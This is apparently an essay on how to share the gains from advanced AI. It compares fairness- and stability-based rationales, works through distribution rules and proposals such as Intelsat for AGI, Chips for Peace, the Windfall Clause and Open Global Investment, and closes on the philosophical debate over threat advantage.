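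The remaining argument concerns the rules of the world economy. Powerful states and institutions enforce these rules, which depend on cooperation and shape the lives of people who never agreed to them. Many philosophers think such rules must be fair to everyone who lives under them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list several that look unfair, such as trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and the practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources. The argument supports sharing with people whom the rules harm, and it would no longer apply if the rules became just. Philosophers disagree about how much equality justice requires across borders, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think an economy with 650 million hungry people fails even the weaker standards.

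This argument depends more than the others on what causes poverty. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million today, mainly because of growth in East and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. Much of that growth came from exports, so the same rules may have harmed some poor countries and helped others. Where the rules are unjust, changing them also looks like a more direct remedy than sharing AI's profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the states able to change the rules are not doing so, and that the responsibility therefore passes to whoever can act.

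### Four rules that people call fair

Someone who accepts all five arguments still has to decide how to divide the money. Suppose a fund has $6,000 to share among four people. A farmer in Malawi lives on $500 a year. A worker in Kenya earns $3,000 by labelling data for AI companies. A retired teacher in Spain has $20,000, and a chip engineer in Taiwan earns $60,000. The engineer made 90% of the group's contribution to AI, the data worker made 10%, and the other two made none.

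Equal shares would give each person $1,500. Priority to the worst off gives each dollar to whoever is poorest at that point. A guaranteed minimum lifts everyone to a floor, here $1,100 a year, or about $3 a day. Reward for contribution divides the money in proportion to what each person put in.

| | Farmer | Data worker | Teacher | Engineer | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
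| **Priority to the worst off** | $4,250 | $1,750 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Guaranteed minimum** | $600 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5,400 |
| **Reward for contribution** | $0 | $600 | $0 | $5,400 | $0 |

Only priority to the worst off and the guaranteed minimum distribute money according to need. Under equal shares, half of the money would go to people who are already comfortable. The farmer's income would still quadruple, which may be why people mistake equal shares for a policy for the poor. Reward for contribution would give the farmer nothing.

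Priority and a minimum also lead to very different allocations. Under priority, the farmer gets $2,500 to catch up with the data worker, and the two split the rest. The minimum costs only $600 and leaves the other $5,400 unallocated. A government that believed only in a minimum could meet it in full and then offer nine-tenths of the fund to a dangerous rival without violating its principles.

The five arguments support different rules for sharing. Human rights support a minimum. The tree of knowledge supports rewarding people for what they contributed, or equal shares if nobody can trace who contributed. Luck of birth comes closest to supporting priority for the worst off. Unjust economic rules could support either priority or a minimum, depending on whether the standards of justice within a country also apply to the whole world, as the philosophers Charles Beitz and Simon Caney believe.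 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't specify amounts. They hold that everyone should get something significant and that some people may deserve more than others, so their universal claim is compatible with a scheme in which the engineer gets the most.

Beneficence does not match any of the four rules, because it means giving money wherever it does the most good. The best use of the money depends on how much a dollar is worth to different people.

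### What $1,000 is worth to rich and poor

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. On this assumption, an extra $1,000 adds:

- For someone living on $1,000 a year: ln(2,000 / 1,000) = 0.693
- For someone living on $50,000 a year: ln(51,000 / 50,000) = 0.0198

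The poorer person gains 35 times as much. For a single extra dollar, the ratio would be 50, the same as the ratio of their incomes. It drops to 35 because the poorer person is already less poor when they receive the last few hundred dollars.

The same method applies to the choice between Malawi and China, assuming everyone in Malawi earns about $600 and everyone in China about $13,000, the national averages. Giving each Malawian $450 adds ln(1,050 / 600) = 0.56 units per person, or about 12 million units across 22 million people. Giving each Chinese person $7 adds about 0.0005 units per person, or roughly 0.75 million units across 1.4 billion people, so the money does about 16 times as much good in Malawi.

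These ratios depend heavily on the logarithm, so 35 should not be treated as a measurement. If well-being rose with the square root of income, which flattens out more slowly, $1,000 would be worth only about 6 times as much to the poorer person. If it followed −1/income, which flattens out faster, $1,000 would be worth 1,275 times as much. Both curves still favour the poor, as do most plausible ones.

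The calculation also leaves out a great deal. It treats income as the only source of well-being, though a sick person's life may depend more on having a clinic nearby. It omits the cost of delivery and the lower prices that make each dollar go further in poor countries. It also leaves out what people have earned or been promised. And it counts only the direct effect on the recipient, so it omits the purpose of paying China, which is to lower the risk of disaster for everyone else.

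The logarithm reflects only that poor people benefit more from the same amount of money, not any special concern for the worst off. Someone who believes in priority thinks the same benefit in wellbeing also matters more when it goes to a person who has less, and so would favour Malawi by more than 16 to one.

### Whether markets would do the job

Deliberate sharing may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. Software travels easily, and in mid-2025 more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Generative AI also threatens to disrupt a smaller share of jobs in low- and middle-income countries (4.5%) than in high-income ones (14.2%), according to World Bank figures in CADE's *World Bank says AI could accelerate development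 in emerging economies*.

In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). By the second quarter, the shares had risen to 28.8% and 16.2%, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Both sources describe a widening gap, and it did widen in percentage points, from 12.1 to 12.6. But in relative terms, use grew by about 5% in each group, and very slightly faster in the South.

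AI use in the poorest countries is much lower than the average for the Global South. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) found that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. People in low-income countries are also less likely to be internet users. The UN's agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income ones. Multiplying the two sets of figures, which come from slightly different years, suggests that about 22% of all people in high-income countries used ChatGPT and about 0.2% in low-income countries, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one.

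According to ITU, two billion people are offline even though 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, so coverage is not usually the problem. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual target for affordability. Countries also need data in local languages, people with digital skills and enough computing power, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Markets will supply these things as customers become able to pay for them, so supply will grow most slowly where the need is greatest. The World Bank's most hopeful forecast is that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Even that forecast, as Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reported, assumes that governments act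 fast to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. The objection is therefore much weaker for farmers in Malawi than for software developers in India.

### National priority, incentives and capture

An American government might say that it owes more to Americans than to Malawians, especially to Americans who lose their jobs to AI. Most people accept some favouritism of this kind, but who should come first depends on how strong it is. Suppose the government counts a citizen's well-being ten times as heavily as a foreigner's. On the logarithmic assumption, giving $1,000 to a Malawian on $1,000 a year still counts for more than giving it to an American on $50,000. Giving it to an American on $10,000 counts for more than either, because the American's gain of 0.095 is weighted to 0.95, against the Malawian's 0.69. National priority is therefore a good reason to put poor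 Americans first, but not average ones.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments suggest another reply. If AI companies built their products from the whole world's knowledge, or profited from unjust trade rules, part of the money never rightfully belonged to America. Few voters are likely to be persuaded by this. Payments to China largely avoid the problem because a government can present them as protection for its own citizens.

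Another objection is that investors who expected to give away their returns might put less money into AI, and the poor would wait longer for new medicines. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh take this seriously. The article of the Universal Declaration that grants everyone a share in science also protects the material interests of the people who produce it, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefit. How much sharing weakens the incentive to invest depends on which returns a company gives up. A company that let people in the poorest countries use its models for free would lose very little revenue, because hardly any of them could have paid. A tax on extraordinary profits could discourage investment more, since investors in AI companies may be betting on those profits. But slower investment has one advantage if developers are racing, because a smaller prize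 gives each of them less reason to cut corners.

The most practical objection is that governments of poor countries would take the money. The World Bank projects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or conflict-affected places, or both. Mahler (2026) writes in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. Even without theft, public money tends to miss the people who need it most. The UN Statistics Division reports that the poorest fifth of the population gets, on average, 18% of government health spending and 21% of education spending, about what they would get if governments ignored need. They get a larger share of cash transfers, 32% on average and 93% in the best-performing countries.

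Sharing with people in need can be worthwhile even if most of the money is wasted. On the logarithmic assumption, if only $20 of every $1,000 reached someone living on $1,000 a year, it would do as much good as giving the full $1,000 to someone living on $50,000. Stolen money is worse than wasted money because it can pay the soldiers who keep a bad government in power. A donor could bypass government ministries by paying people directly through their phones. But according to the ITU, 43% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries do not own a phone, and the poorest are presumably among them.

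### If peace has to come first

Simple arithmetic strongly supports putting peace first. Suppose health programmes in poor countries could save a life for every $5,000, roughly what charity evaluators estimate for the best ones. Then $10 billion would save two million lives. Giving the same money to China would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone on earth by one in 4,000. Anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously would find it hard to rule out a reduction that small.

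But the reduction may be zero, since a rival that fears domination wants security more than cash. The United States could offer inspections or a share in a joint lab, which would reduce its lead but require relatively little money, and still send the $10 billion to Malawi. Advocates of fairness can therefore accept that peace comes first but deny that the money would buy it.

Another argument for sharing with those in need now is that a government that waits for a secure peace before it helps the poor may wait forever, since great powers were rivals long before AI. Some 150 million children are already stunted by hunger, and a later payment will not undo that.

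Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest in passing that people who develop risky technology may owe compensation to those they put at risk. In the worked bargain between a leader and its rival, the race exposed a third state, which had no part in it, to a 10% chance of destruction. On this view, the danger is a reason to pay Malawi, while under the stability rationale it is a reason to pay China. The political philosopher John Rawls denied that dividing goods by threat advantage was a conception of justice at all.

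Even with a good claim to compensation, Malawians would not be safe if the race went badly. For someone who counted only the lives of the 811 million extremely poor, the payment to China would have to cut the risk by more, about one in 400, to save as many of them as the health programmes would. If they believed the payment would achieve more than that, they should want the United States to make it, though they could still call it a ransom.

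## How policies differ under each rationale, and whether one scheme can serve both

A government may accept both rationales for sharing AI's gains, but they call for different policies, with different recipients and terms. If the United States gave the $10 billion from the opening example to an official charged with preventing a race, that official would pay different people, attach different conditions and judge the results by different figures than one charged with reducing poverty.

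| | Designed for stability | Designed for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Governments, and sometimes insiders, who could race, sabotage or seize power | People with the lowest incomes or most serious unmet needs |
| **Size of share** | Enough to beat the recipient's outside option | Enough to meet the need, falling as the recipient gets richer |
| **Form** | Security guarantees, inspections, decision rights, model access, cash | Cash, health care, schooling, AI services that poor people can use |
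| **Conditions** | Restraint that the giver can check | Few, and only to make sure the benefit arrives |
| **Can the giver withdraw it?** | Yes, if the recipient breaks the deal | Only once the need has gone |
| **Who governs** | The parties to the bargain | Trustees or recipients, independent of the givers |
| **Success** | No race, sabotage, coup or revolt | Higher incomes and fewer early deaths |

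The shares justified by the two rationales can move in opposite directions over time. If China's laboratories caught up with America's, securing China's restraint would take a larger share, even though nobody in China had become poorer. Malawi's claim rests on need, so it would shrink if incomes there doubled, even with no change in the AI race.

Either design could include model access, but the kind of access would differ. The United States might offer a rival last year's model through an API that it can filter, slow down or switch off. A clinic in rural Malawi needs a service that works in Chichewa on a cheap phone and stays available. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology can be a better gift than money, because foreign aid tends to come with conditions and distortions, whereas mobile phones have helped people in poor countries to earn, learn and stay healthy. But AI lacks the long record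 that phones have there. People who receive cash can also buy access to AI if it is worth having, or spend the money on food instead.

Dangerous rivals and people in need both want benefits that nobody can take back. The giver wants to be able to withdraw them, to deter rivals from cheating. But if the benefit is a medical service, cutting it off when a government cheats also punishes patients who had no part in the cheating. The scheme could instead apply the penalty to the government's own computing contracts and leave the clinics alone.

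Success is much harder to measure under the stability design. Auditors can count child deaths before and after a health programme, but when peace follows a payment, officials cannot tell whether the payment prevented a war or was unnecessary. They will therefore struggle to learn whether they are paying too much.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, proposes that governments jointly own a project to build AGI and ban frontier training anywhere else. The model is Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in the 1960s to build a global satellite network. The proposal is unusually concrete, with percentages and a draft treaty, though MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

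Five of the nine founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them what MacAskill calls hard power. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its importance to chip-making, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later. So a country with leverage gets a place at the start unless a more powerful country objects. MacAskill admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to letting a single country decide everything.

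Each member would own shares that entitle it to part of the profits. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of 1.875% each. Another 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10% would go free of charge to countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half in proportion to population.

To turn these percentages into dollar amounts, suppose the project costs $1 trillion and eventually returns $10 trillion, and that all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing. The $1 trillion figure is what MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost by the end of the decade.

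| | Share of equity | Pays in | Receives | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 52% | $578 billion | $5.2 trillion | $13,600 |
| **Average other founder (52 million people)** | 1.875% | $21 billion | $188 billion | $3,200 |
| **India (1.45 billion people)** | 0.91% | $0 | $91 billion | $63 |
| **A poor country of 16 million** | 0.036% | $0 | $3.6 billion | $220 |
| **Monaco (39,000 people)** | 0.026% | $0 | $2.6 billion | $66,000 |

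India's share is 5% ÷ 193 = 0.026% from the equal half, plus 5% × 1.45 ÷ 8.2 = 0.88% from the half that follows population, since the world has about 8.2 billion people. The poor country gets the same 0.026% plus only 0.01%. (Members qualify for the free shares too, which would add about 0.06% for an average founder. The table leaves this out.)

Founders have to pay for the shares that produce their large figures. Investors own 90% of the project and cover all of its cost, so an average founder puts in $21 billion. If the project returned less than about $1.1 trillion, the founders would lose money while India and the poor country would still come out ahead. The deal gives founders the right to buy, at cost, a stake that may be worth far more. It also gives them power, in the sense used earlier, while everyone else receives only benefits. Every founder's leaders could shut down the project's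 data centres with a kill switch, and the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders so that the United States could not seize everything once AGI existed.

Monaco has almost no leverage and no unmet need, yet each of its residents would gain about a thousand times as much as each Indian. The difference comes entirely from the equal shares per country, which suit neither rationale but might help win over small states.

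Dividing the free 10% by a different rule would change a lot. Suppose that, of the 811 million people worldwide who live on less than $3 a day, 75 million are in India and 10 million are in the poor country.

| How to divide the free 10% | India | Poor country of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Half equally, half by population (MacAskill's rule)** | $91 billion | $3.6 billion |
| **All by population** | $177 billion | $2 billion |
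| **All by number of people in extreme poverty** | $92 billion | $12 billion |

Of the three rules, population gives the poor country the least, even though it looks like a fair basis. The country would get six times as much if the division followed extreme poverty. India happens to get almost the same under MacAskill's rule as under the poverty rule. Dividing the reserve by the number of extremely poor people comes to about $1,230 each, slightly more than a year's income at $3 a day, which would matter enormously to them. MacAskill's formula sends most of the reserve to governments on behalf of people who are not destitute, and the draft treaty does not require those governments to pass it on.

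The conditions also show which recipients MacAskill had in mind. A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members and has not tried, without permission, to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A country with no frontier laboratory can meet these conditions without changing what it does. China would have to abandon its most advanced work in return for free equity of about 0.9%, whereas the rival in the worked example of a bargain wanted at least 22% of the gains.

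China could buy more shares, and it would also get cheap access to models, permission to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The promise is probably worth more to China than the money. But only founders hold the kill switches, so countries outside the founding group would largely have to trust members to keep the promise.

With a lower limit on training, many more countries would have to give something up to stay in good standing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals whose thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³. A limit near 10²¹ would also restrict universities and small companies in middle-income countries, and their governments could reasonably ask for compensation. The review set global inequality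 aside because the proposals did not directly address it, which suggests that the fairness rationale has had little influence on safety treaties so far.

### Chips for Peace

In MacAskill's plan the supplier countries use their leverage on the United States. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would have the United States and its democratic allies use it together on everyone else. They account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could deny advanced chips to any country that refused to cooperate. Members would make three commitments: to regulate dangerous AI at home, to share the benefits of safe AI, and to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members. The sharing would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments. (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* contains a similar idea, under which only states with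 certified regulation could import advanced chips.)

O'Keefe gives both rationales, arguing that using AI to lift up the whole world economy is a moral imperative and that a generous American offer would also compete with China's development programmes. The states that gain most from AI would pay, and members in the Global South would be "in the driver's seat" when choosing what to receive. The options might include subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training or cash. A scheme designed purely for fairness could hardly give recipients more choice.

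Penalties make it harder for one scheme to serve both rationales. A member that broke the safety rules could face expulsion and lose access to frontier chips and software. Its hospitals would lose access too, even if their patients opposed the government's AI policy.

Compensation for burdens would also be a weak basis for paying Malawi, which has almost no frontier AI to regulate. Malawi's better argument is that it could accept an offer from China with fewer conditions. The more China offers, the more the members have to give Malawi to keep it from accepting.

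O'Keefe warns that sharing could backfire if a country received chips or model weights, then left the agreement and kept them. Benefits should therefore empower the recipient without becoming dangerous if it defects. Chips seem unlikely to meet both conditions, because the monitoring that makes them safer also limits what the recipient can do with them. Cash for poor households comes much closer. A family that has spent its transfer on school fees keeps the benefit whatever its government does next, and money spent that way can't be used to train a model. For poor recipients, then, the risk of defection is a security reason to use the forms of sharing that the fairness rationale already favours.

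### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned to companies instead of states. An AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. In their illustration, the company owes:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
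- 50% of anything above that

A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues could find no company in history whose profits had reached even 1%.

They sketch three ways to distribute the money. Experts could run a fund that finances whatever improves welfare most, a trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary, or teams could build AI tools for the United Nations' development goals. They leave open whether states or individuals should get equal shares, and whether poorer states should get more.

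The welfare fund comes closest to a pure fairness design. Its safeguards could include a cap on what any one country receives and a ban on managers approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. Paying China to slow down would make no sense under its mandate. But the proposal also takes power into account. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in a footnote that the most effective projects are concentrated in the poorest countries and that people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. They suggest the fund could spend a set amount in every country, which would buy the consent of people who do not need the money.

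Stability is mostly a welcome side effect here. Workers who lose their jobs but keep an income have less reason to support drastic political change. A government may also hesitate to nationalise a company that has promised to share its profits with the world, because this would anger everyone else who expected a share.

### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a scheme open to anyone with savings. Companies would build AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors around the world. Rival governments and their citizens could buy in, perhaps up to 20% per country. Some shares would carry ten or a thousand times as many votes as others, and only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could hold these shares.

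Bostrom hopes that powerful people will protect a project they partly own. A Chinese official with money in an American company has a reason to oppose sabotaging it, and an American politician with shares has a reason to oppose confiscating it. He accepts that such ownership is nowhere near enough at present to make China give up its own programme, though it might make the programme a little smaller or less urgent.

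Bostrom also uses the Gini coefficient to argue that the scheme is fairer than an American government project. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. But the improvement comes from adding well-off investors in other countries, and people there with no savings, such as a poor farmer in Malawi, would own nothing in either case.

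Bostrom acknowledges this problem and suggests that charities, religious organisations or governments could buy shares on behalf of the poor. Anthropic's plan to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund is a step in that direction. But the poor would then benefit because of the charity, and open investment would only make shares available for it to buy.

This is why the scheme fits neither rationale neatly. Norway is neither poor nor a threat, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If the fund bought 1.5% of the AGI company, 5.6 million Norwegians would own more of it than 1.45 billion Indians would get free under MacAskill's plan. North Korea could afford almost no shares, although it is poor and can threaten others.

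| | Intelsat for AGI | Chips for Peace | Windfall Clause | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Governments, founders above all | Member governments, especially in the Global South | People worldwide, through a fund or trust | Anyone who buys shares |
| **Size of share** | In proportion to investment, plus a free 10% for countries in good standing | Enough to attract members | A rising fraction of extreme profits | In proportion to investment |
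| **Form** | Equity, model access, promises about sovereignty | Recipients' choice of access, training or cash | Grants, payouts or AI services | Shares, some with extra votes |
| **Conditions** | No attacks and no unauthorised frontier training | Safety rules and export controls | None for individuals | Money, and for extra votes a government that accepts safety rules |
| **Can the giver withdraw it?** | Yes, by a two-thirds vote | Yes, by expulsion | Not easily, because the fund has a contract | Not easily, because investors have property rights |
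| **Who governs** | The United States and the other founders | Member states | Experts or trustees | Shareholders and the host government |
| **Success** | Safe AGI that no single country controls | No catastrophe, and shared prosperity | Higher welfare worldwide | Less reason to race for AGI or seize it |

### The case for combining them

None of these proposals both guarantees the worst off a minimum and gives dangerous rivals enough to stop them racing. A combined scheme would do both by guaranteeing everyone the minimum and making strategic payments on top.

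The best argument that one scheme can serve both rationales is that AI's gains may be vast. If AI raised world output by half, from roughly $120 trillion a year, it would add $60 trillion. Paying $1,100 a year, or about $3 a day, to each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost $0.9 trillion, or 1.5% of that gain. Paying it to everyone alive would cost $9 trillion, or 15%, and nobody would have to work out who was poor. In the worked bargain, avoiding a race saved 20 out of every 100, which could cover either version.

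Bostrom takes the same idea much further, arguing that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every human could have about ten solar systems.

The two layers also need not draw on the same resources, since the United States could offer China mainly security and Malawi mainly cash. Adan and colleagues propose a roughly similar mixture, combining redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

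Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow for unequal shares based on effort, skill and contribution, but they do not include the ability to commit sabotage among the reasons for owing someone more. They could tolerate the strategic layer as a worthwhile concession without calling it fair.

### When the fund is small

If AI raised world output by only 1%, adding $1.2 trillion, the minimum for the extremely poor would take three-quarters of that gain, and the universal version would be unaffordable.

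The Windfall Clause would raise very little in such a world. At today's level of output, a company that earned $200 billion in a year would owe 1% of the last $80 billion, or $800 million. That is about one dollar for each person in extreme poverty. A single company would need annual profits of about $5.6 trillion to finance the whole minimum. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments to start early, even if that put some companies off signing, so that companies would get used to paying and the fund could practise while the stakes were low. This is a sensible way to prepare for enormous profits, but it does not help much if they never come.

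Splitting a small fund between the two purposes can also waste money. Suppose China would close a dangerous project for $8 billion and for nothing less. Dividing the $10 billion evenly would give Malawi $5 billion and waste the other $5 billion, which is too little to get the project closed. Aid has no such threshold, since $5 billion pays for about half as many clinics as $10 billion. A split could work where restraint comes in smaller units, such as opening one more data centre to inspectors. Otherwise the government has to choose between the two purposes, and a scheme meant to serve both gives it no rule for choosing.

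Timing is also a problem, because most of the money arrives after the race is over. One way round this is for a government to hand over shares now and let their value rise later. Bostrom thinks a visible shareholding would reassure investors more than talk of galaxies, though it would reassure them only as far as they trust the United States to honour it.

Until the fund grows, both officials could support a few projects. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications for the development goals, which they regard as promising and low-risk. Better disease surveillance in poor countries would save lives there and make it harder for an engineered virus to spread unnoticed. These projects are worth doing, but they would not stop a race between great powers or bring 811 million people up to $3 a day.

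### When rivals care about relative position

Guaranteeing a minimum to people in need has a fixed cost, so it takes only a small share of AI's gains if those gains are vast. The share needed to pay off a rival doesn't shrink as the gains grow if the rival cares about how it compares with the leader.

Suppose China would accept any deal that left it with at least half as much as the United States. If the gain is $60 trillion, the minimum costs $0.9 trillion and China would require $19.7 trillion of the rest. If the gain is ten times larger, the minimum still costs $0.9 trillion, but China would require $199.7 trillion. The minimum falls from 1.5% of the total to 0.15%, while the share China requires stays at about a third.

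So rivalry over position leaves the minimum affordable but can make the strategic layer impossible. If the United States insisted on 60% and China on 45%, their demands would total 105%, however much the economy grew. Control has the same limit, since only one country can hold a majority of the votes. MacAskill gives the United States 52% because it would probably reject anything less. If the countries' demands are incompatible, only the minimum remains of the combined scheme, and the poor have an income but no protection from the race.

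Funding the minimum can also shift the balance between the United States and China. If the United States alone paid for it, each dollar given to Malawi would narrow the American lead over China. This would hardly matter with gains of $60 trillion, but with gains of $3 trillion, a lead of 2 to 1 would shrink to 1.1 to 1. The obvious solution is for both countries to contribute in proportion to what they receive, which would keep the ratio between them the same.

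Poor people may also care about relative position, with good reason. Someone living on $1,100 a year in a world that had become ten times richer would have enough to survive, but land, housing near good jobs and political influence might be further out of reach than before. A fixed minimum would satisfy the human rights argument but would not address luck egalitarians' objection. Tying the minimum to average income would address it, but would make the minimum expensive again.

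### When something has to be cut

If profits are lower than expected once the scheme is running, the minimum payment is the natural one to cut. Cutting the Netherlands' payment could stop deliveries of chip-making machines, and cutting China's could restart the AI race, whereas cutting the minimum would bring little more than protests from aid organisations.

MacAskill's draft treaty would let the founders abolish the free 10% even if every other shareholder objected. Changing the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, which follow equity, and the founders hold just enough (52% + 15% = 67%). Countries with 1% or less of the investment have no seat on the board, which excludes India and the poor country unless they buy in. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies and individuals bought the whole 23% on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could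 change the treaty by itself. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that check. The arrangement is also temporary, since members would negotiate a new one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

The original Intelsat had a partial remedy. According to Bostrom, one of its two governing bodies gave each country one vote regardless of investment. If a similar body had to approve changes to the minimum, poor countries could block a cut.

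Ownership also offers some protection. Legislatures can cut foreign aid in each annual vote. A trust that owned 10% of the shares outright would not depend on such a vote, and in a bad year its income would fall in proportion with everyone else's instead of being cut first. But a percentage doesn't guarantee a minimum payment. If annual profits came to $1 trillion, 10% would give each extremely poor person about $123. To guarantee each of them $1,100, the project would have to pay the trust before any founder, and the trust would take nearly 90% of that year's profits, which founders would be unlikely to accept.

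O'Keefe and colleagues' Windfall Clause relies on contracts. The fund could sue a company that failed to pay, and a third party could have the right to sue the fund's managers if they misused the money. This seems a good defence against a company that changes its mind, but it is weaker against a government that changes the law.

Bostrom describes a stronger device, in which data centres keep running only as long as enough countries send them a coded signal. MacAskill would reserve such switches for the founders. If poor countries jointly held one, they could shut down the data centres when their payments stopped, so there would be as much reason to pay them for the sake of stability as for fairness. The founders would be reluctant to give them a switch for that reason.

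## Whether the power to do harm can ground a fair claim

If poor countries could shut down the world's largest data centres, rich countries would probably pay them not to. It is less clear that this power would give poor countries a fair claim to the money. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a smaller version of this problem, in which a thin wall separates two musicians.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) asked how two neighbors who can hear each other play should divide their evenings. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each likes playing alone best, but Matthew would rather they both played at once than have silence, while Luke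 would rather have silence. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should get 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

His method depends on what each man could do to the other if talks broke down. The following scores, on a scale common to both men, reproduce his result.

| | Luke | Matthew | Matthew's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play** | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| **Neither plays** | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| **Only Luke plays** | 35 | 12 | −23 |
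| **Only Matthew plays** | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Without an agreement, Matthew increases his lead by playing and Luke reduces it by playing, whatever the other does. So both play, and Matthew ends up 3 ahead. Braithwaite's method divides the evenings to preserve this lead. Matthew gets 26 and Luke 17, because (26 × 20 − 17 × 23) / 43 = 3. If both playing at once had left them level, with the other scores unchanged, Matthew would have got 23 evenings and Luke 20. So Matthew's tolerance for noise gains him three evenings, which are his threat advantage.

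Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, replied by changing the example so that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke is a violinist. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He accepted the mathematics as an account of how amoral egoists might bargain, but thought it left out morality. Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, objected instead that Braithwaite divided satisfaction when he should have divided opportunity.

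In Rawls's own procedure, people agree on binding rules for settling complaints before they know what the complaints will be. Each person chooses cautiously, as though an enemy were going to assign him his place. Matthew has no reason to propose that evenings go to whoever minds noise least, because his next neighbour may mind it even less than he does. Rawls argued that since nobody can tailor the rules to himself, everyone could accept equality as a starting point and allow inequalities only where everyone gains from them.

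Starting from equality removes the leader's advantages as well as the laggard's threats. In the toy bargain over gains of 100, the leader got 75 and the laggard 25, or 60 and 40 if the laggard could commit sabotage. From an equal start each has 50, and the leader may take more only if that also makes the laggard better off. In a later book, quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025), Rawls rejected threat advantage, political power, wealth and native talent as bases for justice.

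Rawls's rule may still allow some payments to dangerous rivals. If paying China prevents a race, everyone gains from the inequality, including Malawians. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar problem about high pay for talented people who would otherwise work less. He compared the case for it to a kidnapper's argument: children should be with their parents, the parents will not get their child back unless they pay, so they should pay. The parents may be right to pay, but the kidnapper cannot use the argument to justify himself, because he is the one who makes the payment necessary. Similarly, it could be wise to pay a rival that has no claim to the money.

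### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Braithwaite's approach belongs to an old tradition in which justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would accept because each of them is better off than with no rules. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that people who could all kill one another would give up some of their freedom in return for peace. On this view, the power to do harm matters because others agree not to hurt you so that you will not hurt them. If you could not hurt them anyway, they would gain nothing from the agreement.

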